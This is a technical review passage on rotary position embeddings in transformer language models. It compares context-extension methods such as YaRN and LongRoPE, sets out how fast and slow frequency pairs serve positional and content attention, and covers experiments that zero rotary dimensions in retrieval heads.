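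Dilution cannot fully explain why the temperature helps. Peng and colleagues measured perplexity on 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, using the original Llama 7B model at s = 8, and split each document into segments of 2,048 tokens. The best temperature was mostly the same in every segment. Tokens in the first segment have no more competitors than they had in training, so the slowed rotations probably also blur the scores. Peng and colleagues give no derivation for the formula for t, which they fitted to the temperatures that gave the lowest perplexity in Llama models of four sizes, without fine-tuning.

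Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* that spread-out, or highly uncertain, attention leads to retrieval errors, and that further training on longer texts reduces this uncertainty.

### What each part of YaRN contributes

Peng and colleagues tested the frequency rule, which they call NTK-by-parts, with and without the temperature. The table shows the perplexity of the first-generation Llama 7B model on mathematical texts. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

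| Method | s = 8, no fine-tuning, 2,048 tokens | s = 8, no fine-tuning, 16,384 tokens | s = 16, 400 steps, 2,048 tokens | s = 16, 400 steps, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | above 10 | above 10 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 4.64 | above 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| Frequency rule only | 4.98 | 5.79 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.37 | 3.33 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, the temperature accounts for much of YaRN's advantage. The frequency rule alone keeps the model working at 16,384 tokens, where NTK-aware scaling fails, but it does worse on shorter texts. At s = 16 without fine-tuning, the frequency rule alone gives a perplexity above 10 at 8,192 tokens, while full YaRN gives 3.45 at 32,768. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the temperature makes little difference at either end of the window, possibly because a model can learn sharper attention by enlarging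 its query and key matrices.

The extended models still do worse on short text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25, the original model scored 35.7. The fine-tuned s = 16 models scored 25.9 with position interpolation, 27.7 with NTK-aware scaling, 32.7 with the frequency rule and 30.0 with YaRN. Adding the temperature to the frequency rule thus lowered the score by 2.7 points, although the paper describes YaRN as having no downsides. Llama-2-7B lost less, dropping from 43.8 to 42.5 at s = 16.

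Extending Llama-2-7B to 65,536 tokens took 400 training steps, about 1.7 billion tokens, and 256 hours on A100 GPUs. Another 200 steps and 128 hours doubled the window to 131,072. Both stages used training texts of 65,536 tokens, yet the final model had a perplexity of 2.37 at 131,072 tokens and retrieved passkeys with 99.4 per cent accuracy. This could work because the original training already covered the slow pairs' phases. At s = 32, their phases at 131,072 tokens are the same as those at 4,096 in the original training.

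Peng and colleagues put the training time at 640 hours for position interpolation to 16,384 tokens, 6,400 for Code Llama and 64,000 for Xiong and colleagues' models. The larger figures reflect training on far more text, so they are a poor measure of the frequency rules. In a closer comparison at s = 2, YaRN used fewer training steps than position interpolation but did not reach a lower perplexity. Llama-2-7B scored 3.35 at 8,192 tokens after 400 steps with YaRN and 3.34 after 1,000 steps with position interpolation.

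### The pairs in between

vLLM, a program for running language models, treats the middle pairs differently from the published formula. It blends by a pair's place in the order instead of by its number of turns. Pair 33 is halfway between pairs 20 and 46, so its γ is 0.5 in vLLM and 0.15 in the formula. At s = 8, this gives the pair a wavelength of 1,290 tokens instead of 2,833. Two models that both use "YaRN" can therefore turn some pairs at speeds that differ by more than a factor of two.

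Tian and colleagues argue that the choice matters. They treat the pairs as digits of a number, where each pair slows by the product of the steps between neighbouring pairs before it. NTK-aware scaling takes equal steps from pair 0 to pair 63. YaRN takes all its steps in the middle group, because the fast pairs share a factor of 1 and the slow pairs share a factor of s. Position interpolation does not fit this scheme, since it also slows pair 0, which has no steps before it. They interpret it as a rescaling of the position itself.

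Tian and colleagues prove that YaRN increases the slowdown from one pair to the next by smaller steps towards the slow end. At s = 8 in the worked model, the slowdown grows by about 14 per cent from pair 21 to pair 22, but only 3.5 per cent from pair 44 to pair 45. It therefore builds up early, among the faster middle pairs, which help separate nearby tokens. Their own method, MrRoPE-Pro, uses steps that grow towards the slow end, which leaves pair 33 with a wavelength of about 1,240 tokens. It treats the fast and slow groups as YaRN does, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the middle pairs.

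Without fine-tuning, MrRoPE-Pro raised RULER scores at 128,000 tokens from 79.9 to 86.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 50.1 to 53.2 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It also lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 6.02 to 5.72. A version with equal steps in the middle group did better than YaRN on shorter texts but slightly worse at the end of the window.

The proof that YaRN's steps shrink holds only for s below 32. With the same formula, the steps are equal at s = 32 and grow above it. In vLLM's version they grow at every s, and its value for pair 33 is close to MrRoPE-Pro's. The criticism therefore applies only to the published formula at moderate extensions, and the measured advantage over YaRN may depend on which version was the baseline.

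Wu and colleagues, who compared histograms of rotation angles, either divide a pair's frequency by s or leave it unchanged, with no blending. They calculate how far each option would move the pair's histogram from its trained shape, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They divide the frequency only if doing so reduces the divergence by more than a set margin.

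Wu and colleagues tuned the margin so that the method divides the frequencies of 40 pairs in Llama-2-7B at s = 2 and 32 pairs at s = 4. Only 18 pairs are slow, so at least 22 of the divided pairs at s = 2 and 14 at s = 4 had completed a turn in training. At s = 4, the fine-tuned model's LongBench-E average was about 1.5 points higher than with YaRN, and its short-text average stayed within 0.03 points of the original model's. This is some evidence that a smooth transition between groups is unnecessary, at least after fine-tuning at a small s.

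### LongRoPE's search

In *LongRoPE*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced hand-made rules with a search. They had found that YaRN without fine-tuning was unreliable across types of text. With Llama-2-7B extended to 8,192 tokens, YaRN's perplexity on mathematical texts was 3.49, better than position interpolation's 3.65. On books, YaRN's perplexity was 32.64, worse than position interpolation's 10.65, and it rose sharply after about 7,000 tokens.

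LongRoPE searches for a factor by which to slow each pair, between 1 and 1.25s in steps of 0.01, and for the number of tokens at the start of the text that keep their original rotation. At s = 4 there are about 4 × 10^167 combinations, too many to test one by one, so LongRoPE uses an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling, YaRN and random variations on them. It measures the model's perplexity on five books with each set of factors, keeps the best sets, and mutates or combines them to produce the next round. Each pair must be slowed at least as much as the faster pair before it, which rules out most combinations.

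For Llama-2-7B at 16,384 tokens without fine-tuning, LongRoPE's searched factors gave a perplexity of 11.34 on books, compared with 20.49 for position interpolation and 23.29 for dynamic NTK. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between LongRoPE and YaRN. On mathematical texts at 65,536 tokens, LongRoPE's factors gave a perplexity of 3.22 before fine-tuning and 2.36 after, while YaRN gave 4.15 before and 2.42 after.

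LongRoPE leaves the first tokens unscaled because they receive a large share of attention. In one comparison, this gave a small gain at 32,768 tokens, lowering perplexity from 13.00 to 11.51, and made no difference at 2 million tokens. The paper's explanation is incomplete, because the token at position 0, which is usually the attention sink, does not rotate whatever the scaling factor. Leaving that token unscaled changes nothing, so any benefit must come from the tokens just after it.

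As a side effect of leaving the first positions unscaled, attention scores no longer depend only on the distance between two tokens. If positions 0 to 15 keep their original rotation and a dimension pair otherwise slows by a factor of 8, the token at position 16 rotates as if it were at position 2. The token at position 15 still rotates as if it were at 15, so in that dimension pair it appears to come 13 places after the token at 16.

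To reach 2 million tokens, an extension of 512 times, Ding and colleagues worked in stages:

1. They searched for factors for 128,000 and 256,000 tokens on the original Llama-2-7B.
2. They fine-tuned the model for 400 steps with the 128,000-token factors, then switched to the 256,000-token factors for another 600 steps.
3. They ran a second search on the fine-tuned model for a further extension of 8 times, with no more training.

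Going straight to 256,000 tokens worked less well, with a perplexity of 4.51 at 32,768 tokens, compared with 2.66 for the staged model. The two rounds of fine-tuning took about 6,700 A100 hours, compared with 384 for YaRN's extension to 131,072 tokens.

The final model could copy a passkey number from anywhere in the window, with at least 90 per cent accuracy at every length tested up to 2 million tokens. But its perplexity on long books rose from 6.17 at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens to 7.08 at 2 million, so the last three quarters of the window made its predictions worse. Using YaRN's factors in place of the second search gave a perplexity of 8.27.

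The large extension also crowds the positions in short texts. Ding and colleagues searched again for smaller factors to use with texts of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and the model switches to them when a text is short. The switch lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 4.51 to 3.85, still above the original model's 3.58. It raised the average score on four short-text benchmarks from 47.9 to 50.8, compared with about 54 for the original model.

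### LongRoPE2 and under-trained slow pairs

According to the phase argument, slow pairs need only be slowed by a factor of s, but somewhat larger factors often work better in practice. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the slow pairs are under-trained, so their usable range of phases is shorter than the range that occurred in training. YaRN's early failure on books, at 7,000 tokens instead of 8,192, would fit this explanation, since YaRN slows these pairs by exactly s.

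Long distances are rare in training. In a text of length L, only a quarter of token pairs are more than L/2 apart, and 1 per cent are more than 0.9L apart. Few of these distant tokens are related. A fast dimension pair goes through its full circle many times in every text, while the slowest goes through its small arc once, with little useful signal near the end. Shang and colleagues infer that some dimension pairs that complete a turn or two are also under-trained, so full slowing should extend to faster pairs.

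The search covers both this boundary and the factors beyond it, which can range from s to 2s. Raising the base scales the faster pairs so that their factors match the others at the boundary. The search scores candidates with a needle test instead of ordinary perplexity. Each text is a book with a number planted at the start and a question about it at the end. Perplexity is measured only on the answer's tokens, so that easily predicted words don't dominate the result.

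For an extension to 128,000 tokens, the search moved the boundary from pair 35 to pair 30 in Llama-3-8B, and from 31 to 25 in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters and 48 pairs per head. The pairs at the new boundaries make nearly the same number of turns in training, 2.8 and 2.7. This suggests that the boundary depends on that number, although two models are a small sample.

Shang and colleagues then trained each version on 10 billion tokens. The table gives MMLU scores and RULER scores at 128,000 tokens. "NTK" here uses Liu and colleagues' formula for the base, which slows every slow pair by a factor of at least s.

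| Method | Phi-3-mini, RULER | Phi-3-mini, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, RULER | Llama-3-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70.78 | – | 66.62 |
| YaRN | 39.37 | 63.22 | 49.39 | 62.25 |
| YaRN, new boundary | 44.39 | 62.30 | 71.46 | 64.30 |
| NTK | 49.37 | 66.43 | 73.19 | 63.84 |
| NTK, new boundary | 54.42 | 65.31 | 77.25 | 64.70 |
| LongRoPE | 53.71 | 67.26 | 73.40 | 64.69 |
| LongRoPE2 | 58.81 | 70.04 | 82.03 | 65.01 |

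Moving the boundary improved long-text scores for both older methods, which is good evidence that full slowing should start earlier. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because Shang and colleagues did not train models on texts with more or fewer long-range dependencies to check whether the boundary moves. Slowing further is not always better, since NTK's factors for the slow pairs are much larger than LongRoPE's but its RULER scores are lower.

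The test used to guide the search also affected the results. With ordinary perplexity on the same books, Llama-3-8B scored 78.68 on RULER instead of 82.03, and Phi-3-mini scored 50.23 instead of 58.81.

LongRoPE2 protects the model's performance on short texts by training it with two sets of frequencies, so the same attention heads must work with both. Of the 10 billion training tokens, 3 billion come from texts that fit in the original context window and use the original frequencies. The other 7 billion come from longer texts and use the new frequencies. The finished model uses the original frequencies until the input and output together exceed the original window. It then switches to the new ones and recalculates its stored keys once, which takes about as long as generating 16 to 25 tokens.

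Training with only the new frequencies reduced Phi-3-mini's MMLU score from 70.07 to 66.56 and Llama-3-8B's from 65.01 to 64.57. It also reduced their RULER scores at 128,000 tokens by 2.6 and 1.9 points. When trained with both the original and new frequencies, the models kept 97.6 and 98.6 per cent of their original short-text performance. *Position Encoding in Transformers* cautions against expecting the same results from every model.

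Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Shang and colleagues report 49.39 on RULER for Llama-3-8B with YaRN after training, while Tian and colleagues report 79.9 for the instruction-tuned version with YaRN and no long-text training. Instruction tuning and different versions of YaRN could each account for part of the gap. The ranking of methods within each paper is more informative than the scores.

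### Methods in released models

Shang and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 as a YaRN model, but Llama 3.1's rule has different limits and no temperature. It leaves pairs unchanged if they make more than 4 turns over the original context of 8,192 tokens, divides the frequencies of pairs that make less than one turn by 8, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between, according to their number of turns. With a base of 500,000, pairs 0 to 28 are unchanged, pairs 29 to 34 are blended, and pairs 35 to 63 are slowed by the full factor of 8. With YaRN's limit of 32 turns, the blend would begin at pair 19.

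Llama 3.1's window is 16 times the original length, but its slow pairs are scaled by a factor of only 8, so they pass their original range at 65,536 tokens. Meta trained the model up to the full window, in six stages and on 800 billion tokens, which should have made the new phases familiar. Even so, Shang and colleagues found that its RULER score falls considerably beyond about 64,000 tokens. Under-training of the slow pairs would produce a drop near this length, but the match may be a coincidence.

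Microsoft used LongRoPE in the 128,000-token versions of Phi-3, according to Ding and colleagues. YaRN is common among the open-weight models of 2025, including Qwen3. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use it, to extend a window of 4,096 tokens by a factor of 32. Google's Gemma 3 combines a raised base with position interpolation, but only in the layers that attend to the whole text. Its other layers attend to a short window of recent tokens and keep a base of 10,000.

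Transformers, a widely used software library for language models, supports position interpolation, dynamic NTK, YaRN and LongRoPE, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Rotary Embedding*. The library also allows separate rotary settings for full-attention and short-window layers, so extending the context can change the rotations in some layers and not others. A correction from May 2026, shown in SemanticDiff's *fix(rope)*, makes the library's check of YaRN settings work with models that have these separate settings.

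## What do attention heads use fast and slow rotations for at the trained length?

In trained models, queries and keys are largest in the slow pairs. The few heads with strong fast pairs tend to attend to a fixed offset, such as the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns in Google's Gemma 7B and concluded that fast pairs encode position and slow pairs encode content. Later studies support the conclusion about fast pairs but qualify the one about slow pairs.

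### Where trained models put their norm

Each attention head in Gemma 7B has 256 coordinates, or 128 pairs. The model's base is 10,000 and its trained length is 8,192 tokens, so pairs 100 to 127 are slow. Barbero and colleagues ran ten Shakespeare quotations through the model and measured the norm, or length, of each pair's arrow in the queries and keys. In every layer, the average norm was much higher towards the slow end, with distinct high-norm bands starting at about pair 102. Fast pairs had noticeably high norms mainly in the first and last layers.

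The rotation seems to cause this pattern, because value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, show no similar pattern. The query norms also looked much the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bands start at about pair 40 of 64. The slow group, counted over that model's original 8,192 tokens, starts at pair 35, so the bands again lie within it.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, showed that training produces the concentration on low frequencies. A randomly initialised Qwen2.5-1.5B used every frequency almost equally, while the trained model relied mostly on low ones. The trained model's pattern was stable across instruction prompts and maths problems, and Llama-2-7B had a similar pattern.

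Norms show only how much a pair could affect the score. A pair whose arrows have lengths u and v changes the dot product by at most uv, and not at all if the arrows are at right angles. A pair that adds the same amount to every key's score has no effect on the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Barbero and colleagues also note that the middle pairs could still play a role, because their norms are small but not zero.

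Wu and colleagues instead measure "energy", the average of a² + b², where a and b are the coefficients of cos(ω_i Δ) and sin(ω_i Δ) in the pair's contribution. Unlike separate averages of query and key norms, energy is computed from each query and key together. But a² + b² equals (uv)², so energy still gives only an upper limit on the effect. Zeroing a pair, which deletes its contribution to the score, tests the effect more directly, and other researchers have done this in retrieval heads.

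### How fast pairs pick out the previous token

Two heads in Gemma 7B's first layer have unusually strong fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, whatever the words are. The last layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each also have a current-token head with unusually strong fast pairs.

Barbero and colleagues show how RoPE can produce such a head. Give every token the same key, so that the words make no difference, and make every query equal to that key turned back by one step, the angle ω_i. At position m, RoPE turns the query forward by mω_i. It turns the key at position m − 1 forward by (m − 1)ω_i, which is one step less, so the two arrows line up exactly. At any other distance they don't, and the pair contributes

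A_i cos(ω_i(Δ − 1)).

The table gives the cosine for three of Gemma 7B's pairs.

| Distance Δ | Pair 0 | Pair 1 | Pair 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.42 | −0.29 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

With pair 0, an amplitude of 10 gives the previous token about 100 times the weight of either neighbour. Pair 127 turns 0.006 degrees per token, so the same preference would need an amplitude of about 800 million. But one fast pair is not enough in a long text, because its rotation repeats. Pair 0 makes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so the token at distance 45 scores nearly as high as the previous one. Pair 1 points the opposite way at that distance and cancels the false match. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum text length, large enough arrows bring the weight on the previous token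 as close to 1 as desired.

If Gemma 7B learned this construction, its heads' scores should be close to the highest value that the query and key norms allow, which a score reaches only if query and key align perfectly. The two current-token heads reached roughly 70 to 90 per cent of that maximum. The previous-token head matched the construction less closely, reaching only 18 to 45 per cent, but its score for the previous token was still at least 10 higher than for the current one, a decisive lead.

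A single NoPE head cannot form either pattern. If a text consists of a start token followed by the same word twice, the two copies have identical keys, so the last token gives them identical scores and neither can get more than half the attention. The proof applies to a head that works directly on the word embeddings, as in the first layer. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, lower heads mix different contexts into the two copies, and their vectors differ in higher layers. Deeper NoPE models can use this difference to recover position.

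It is unclear why Gemma 7B has current-token heads. They largely do what the residual connection already does, which is carry each token's vector forward unchanged. Barbero and colleagues suggest these heads might be a training "bug".

### A head that uses both

Another head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In "I'm", the "m" attends to the apostrophe. The head therefore depends on both content and position. The fast pairs detect an apostrophe one place back, while pair 118, at the slow end of the frequency range, directs attention to the start token by default.

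In pair 118, all ordinary tokens have roughly the same query arrow, (−4.1, 11.3), and the same key arrow, (11.2, −3.5), so their dot product is about −85.5. The start token's key arrow is (−2.5, 1.3), and its dot product with the same query is about 24.9. After division by √256 = 16, the pair raises the start token's score by 1.6 and lowers every ordinary token's by 5.3, which multiplies the start token's weight relative to theirs by about 1,000. With all pairs included, the start token scores about 2 and most other tokens score between 0 and −12. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, which gives it about 150 times the start token's weight.

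Pair 118 makes just over a quarter turn in 8,192 tokens. Putting these arrows into the score formula shows that, at every distance in the trained window, the pair still raises the start token's score and lowers the scores of ordinary tokens. By the same calculation, its contribution changes sign at a distance of about 11,000 tokens for the start token and 12,000 for ordinary tokens. Barbero and colleagues also expect the mechanism to break in long enough texts.

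### Why content needs slow pairs, and where they fail

A content head should give a matching token about the same score wherever it occurs. Fast pairs do this poorly, since moving an aligned key by one token lowers pair 0's cosine from 1 to 0.54. Slow pairs do it better, and moving the key by 1,000 tokens lowers pair 118's cosine by only 2 per cent. Barbero and colleagues therefore claim that slow pairs carry content. They explain the benefit of raising the base in the same way, since a higher base supplies more pairs that barely rotate.

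They prove that such a channel fails when the text is long enough. Their theorem concerns a head with a single rotating pair that must give nearly all its attention to one target token, wherever that token is. In a long enough text, the head fails for some arrangements of the tokens. Because ω_i is never a rational multiple of a full turn, the phase comes arbitrarily close to every angle as the distance grows. To get more than half the attention, the target needs the highest score. If that score is positive, moving the target to a suitable distance makes it negative, and moving some other token can make that token's score positive. If the target's score is already zero or negative, the second move is enough.

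A head without rotation has no such limit, because its scores do not change with distance. The theorem does not give a specific length at which the failure occurs, and real heads add up the contributions of many pairs. As a rough guide, aligned arrows reach a right angle after a quarter of a wavelength. That is about 14,600 tokens for the slowest pair in Gemma 7B, and 640,000 for the slowest pair in a 128-dimensional head with a base of 500,000.

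### Training with the slowest pairs un-rotated

If slow pairs carry content, their rotation is a drawback and removing it should do no harm. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which keeps the rotation in the fastest fraction p of the pairs and sets the frequency of the rest to zero. The pairs with zero frequency still contribute to the score, but their contribution no longer depends on distance. p-RoPE is ordinary RoPE at p = 1 and NoPE at p = 0.

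They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens, once on Wikipedia and once on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Each model has 128 pairs per head, and the base is 10,000 unless the table lists another value. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| 0 to 31 (p = 0.25) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
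| 0 to 95 (p = 0.75) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| 32 to 127 | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| All | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All, base of 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |

Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of pairs, which includes all the slow pairs and four others, lowered perplexity by half a per cent on Wikipedia and made almost no difference on FlanV2. There were no repeated runs to show how much these results vary by chance, so the safest reading is that the slow pairs do not need to be rotated at this length. Barbero and colleagues expect larger gains on longer texts but lacked the computing power to test this.

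Removing rotation from the fastest quarter of pairs also did little harm. Perplexity was slightly better than with full RoPE on Wikipedia and 0.4 per cent worse on FlanV2. A model trained from scratch can presumably form its position heads from the next fastest pairs, or across several layers, so the experiment does not show which pairs an already trained model needs.

At p = 0.25, the longest remaining wavelength is only 58 tokens, but the model still closed 83 per cent of the perplexity gap between NoPE and full RoPE on Wikipedia and 66 per cent on FlanV2. Rotation therefore improves perplexity mostly by helping the model distinguish nearby tokens.

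Later results also indicate that rotation is useful in only some of the pairs. *LeRoPE* retested p = 0.75 in models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and found small improvements at every size except the smallest. At 608 million parameters, for example, perplexity fell from 13.88 to 13.87. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10 per cent of the dimensions can match full RoPE's final loss, depending on the architecture and text length. Rotating even fewer dimensions slowed training and could cause loss spikes.

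Google has since adopted p-RoPE in its Gemma 4 models. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, these models use it in the layers that attend to the whole text. *Gemma 4* (2026) gives p as 0.25, so only the fastest quarter of the pairs rotate in those layers. The other layers attend to a sliding window of recent tokens and do not use p-RoPE, which may be why rotating so few pairs is enough.

### Are slow pairs still positional?

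Wu and colleagues object that a pair insensitive to small changes in position still carries positional information. A slow pair changes the score gradually with distance, so it can distinguish the beginning of a text from the end, but not neighbouring tokens from each other. They propose that training selects frequencies to match the distances over which the data contain useful information.

Their argument starts from a pair's positional contrast at distance r, defined as 1 − cos(ωr). Contrast rises from 0 to a maximum of 2 at half a wavelength, π/ω, and then falls, so that beyond this point two different distances have the same contrast. Wu and colleagues call this half-wavelength the frequency's field. Suppose that all the distances relevant to a task lie between 0 and W, with some distribution P, and require the field to cover them, so that ω is at most π/W. The average contrast is

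U(ω) = ∫ (1 − cos(ωr)) dP(r).

The derivative of U with respect to ω is ∫ r sin(ωr) dP(r). As long as ω is below π/W, every angle ωr lies between 0 and π, where the sine is not negative. U therefore rises until ω reaches the limit π/W, which is the best allowed frequency. If the dependencies are twice as wide, the best allowed frequency is half as high.

To test the prediction, they generated sequences of 4,096 numbers divided into blocks of length B. Each number was its block's underlying value, +1 or −1, plus random noise. A two-layer network with one attention head per layer had to output the number 16 places back. For block lengths from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency used in the second layer fell in inverse proportion to B, with a best fit of 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B.

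The inverse trend is stronger evidence than the constant. The theorem gives exactly π/W because it requires the field to cover W. Without that requirement, the average contrast in the block data would be highest at 2π/B. The task also depends on a single distance, so a head that always attended 16 places back would solve it perfectly at any block length. The network trained for only 200 steps and had apparently learned to use the correlations within each block instead.

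In a second experiment with more natural text, Wu and colleagues trained 12-layer models on generated school maths problems that took 2, 5 or 10 operations to solve. The longer problems spread relevant information over greater distances, and the models trained on them used lower frequencies. In ordinary language, relevant information lies at many distances, from neighbouring words to whole documents, so the theorem predicts that a range of frequencies will be useful.

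The theorem cannot explain the slowest pairs. No dependency in training is wider than the trained length L, so the best frequency is never below π/L (a wavelength of 2L). In Gemma 7B, pairs 110 to 127 have longer wavelengths. The apostrophe head uses one of them, pair 118, to distinguish the start token from all others by content.

The frequencies learned in *LeRoPE* support both accounts. Training pushed most of the slow pairs towards a frequency of zero, as expected if they work best as content channels. But the dominant pair, whose wavelength was 2.2 times the trained length, was almost purely positional. Its wavelength is close to the longest that the frequency theorem gives, which is twice the trained length, for dependencies that span the whole window. Models with standard fixed frequencies had no dominant pair, and their positional contributions were much smaller and spread over several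 pairs.

### Telling positional from content behaviour

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that respond to position from heads that respond to content by what happens to their attention scores when tokens swap places. Norms and wavelengths do not show this difference directly. A head acts positionally on a text if each position keeps its score whichever token moves into it, and symbolically (by content) if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. A NoPE head is always symbolic, and a RoPE head whose keys are all identical is always positional. The paper proves that a head can be both at once only if it gives every earlier token the same score.

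They measured both tendencies in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The prompt listed 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped statements and compared the average attention each received before and after the swap. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and heads in later layers were mostly symbolic. When they scored each rotary pair separately, slow pairs were symbolic and moderately fast pairs were positional across the model's heads. Qwen2 and Llama 3 models gave similar results.

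The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. This seems to conflict with the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, but the averaging could explain it. Each statement is about six tokens long and pair 0 completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so any preference for particular tokens within a statement would largely average out.

A head's behaviour also depended on the question. It was mostly symbolic when the question was about the first person in the list, and became more positional as the person's place moved towards the end. The same head can therefore act as a "position head" on one input and a "content head" on another.

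To test whether a head's frequency determines which tasks it can learn, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a single head and a single frequency, which they varied. In the index task, the model had to return the symbol at a numbered place in a list. In the retrieval task, it had to find an earlier symbol that matched the last one and return the number attached to it. Models with low frequencies failed the index task, and models with high frequencies failed the retrieval task. In another task, the model had to find the most recent of several matches, which requires both content and position. Models with one frequency could not solve it, but models that combined a frequency of zero with a moderate one could.

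Accuracy also varied with the answer's position in the list. It was lowest in the middle when the frequency was too low for the index task, and highest in the middle when the frequency was too high for retrieval. Urrutia and colleagues derive both patterns from the attention weights in simplified versions of the heads.

Their solution to the index task resembles the previous-token construction. All keys point the same way, and each query is turned to line up with the key at the requested position. For a list of n symbols, they use the frequency π/n, the value Wu and colleagues' theorem gives for a width of n. At frequencies above 2π/n, more than one position can get the top score.

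A follow-up paper, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), found the same arrangement of keys and queries in a trained 12-layer model with one head per layer. The model learned to follow a chain of steps through a text, guided either by numbers that gave the distance to jump back or by matching letters. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number task used both types of head, while the letter task used only symbolic heads.

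The follow-up also proves that, in the index construction with arrows of fixed length, the correct place can lead the runner-up by at most 2π²/n², so doubling the list cuts the maximum lead to a quarter. A previous-token head avoids this problem because it needs only one offset and can combine several fast pairs. With unchanged frequencies, the model trained on letters stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the trained length. The model trained on numbers hardly worked beyond its trained length.

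## Which rotary dimensions do retrieval heads depend on?

Retrieval heads depend mainly on the slowest pairs. When researchers zero these pairs in the retrieval heads, models lose most of their ability to find a fact in a text, whereas zeroing the same number of fast pairs does little harm. Retrieval therefore depends on something the slow pairs carry, but not necessarily their rotation, because zeroing a pair also removes its content.

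### Zeroing dimensions in question answering

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) reasoned in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that a fast pair cannot reliably raise the score of a token that may be anywhere in a long text. They predicted that heads that retrieve over long distances would make little use of the fast pairs.

The first test was a toy task, using attention with 128 dimensions. The model learned 1,000 combinations of a query, a key and a value. In each trial it received 128 of the keys with their values, at positions up to 2,048, and had to return the value that belonged to a given query. With RoPE, training gave the fast dimensions smaller weights than the slow ones. Removing the fastest dimensions afterwards barely changed the loss, while removing the slowest raised it sharply. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE. A key's position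 is irrelevant to its value in this task, so the result shows how a head adapts to rotation that doesn't help with the task.

The main experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one containing the answer was placed 1st, 10th or 20th. To find retrieval heads, Chiang and Yogatama measured each head's attention from the question and answer to the instruction and documents, ignoring the first token. They selected heads that scored above 0.5 and zeroed some of the 128 dimensions in each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

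| Dimensions zeroed | Llama, answer in 1st document | Llama, 10th | Llama, 20th | Llama, average | OLMo, average | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Fastest 32 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Slowest 16 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Slowest 32 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In Llama, zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions did no harm when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. OLMo showed a similar pattern, losing 17 points when the answer was in the first document and 1 point when it was in the last. Qwen lost 37 to 41 points wherever the answer was.

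The pattern in Llama and OLMo may arise because more pairs rotate only slightly over a short distance. Pair 28 in Llama-3.1-8B rotates 37 degrees over 200 tokens, but makes one and a half full turns over 3,000. Without the slowest pairs, a head could still use pairs like this one to match a nearby token by its content, but not a distant one.

The published version of the paper added more tasks. Zeroing the slowest 32 dimensions cut passkey accuracy from 100 per cent to zero in both Llama and Qwen. In a larger OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, it cut accuracy from 78.0 to 50.1 per cent when the answer was in the first document. Zeroing the fastest 64 dimensions, half of the total, left that accuracy at 80.3 per cent.

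Chiang and Yogatama also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of short school maths problems that require no long-distance retrieval. Zeroing the slowest 32 dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy from 59.7 to 0.4 per cent and Qwen's from 81.8 to 0.1 per cent. The slow dimensions in these heads therefore matter for short texts too, and part of the loss on long texts could come from general damage to the model.

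### A needle test with controls

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, added controls for this kind of damage. The test hides a random five-character passphrase in a book passage and asks for it at the end. Recall is the share of texts for which the model returns the passphrase exactly. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight fell on the passphrase when the model answered, in more than 10 per cent of texts. In the first four models examined, 4 to 9 per cent of heads qualified.

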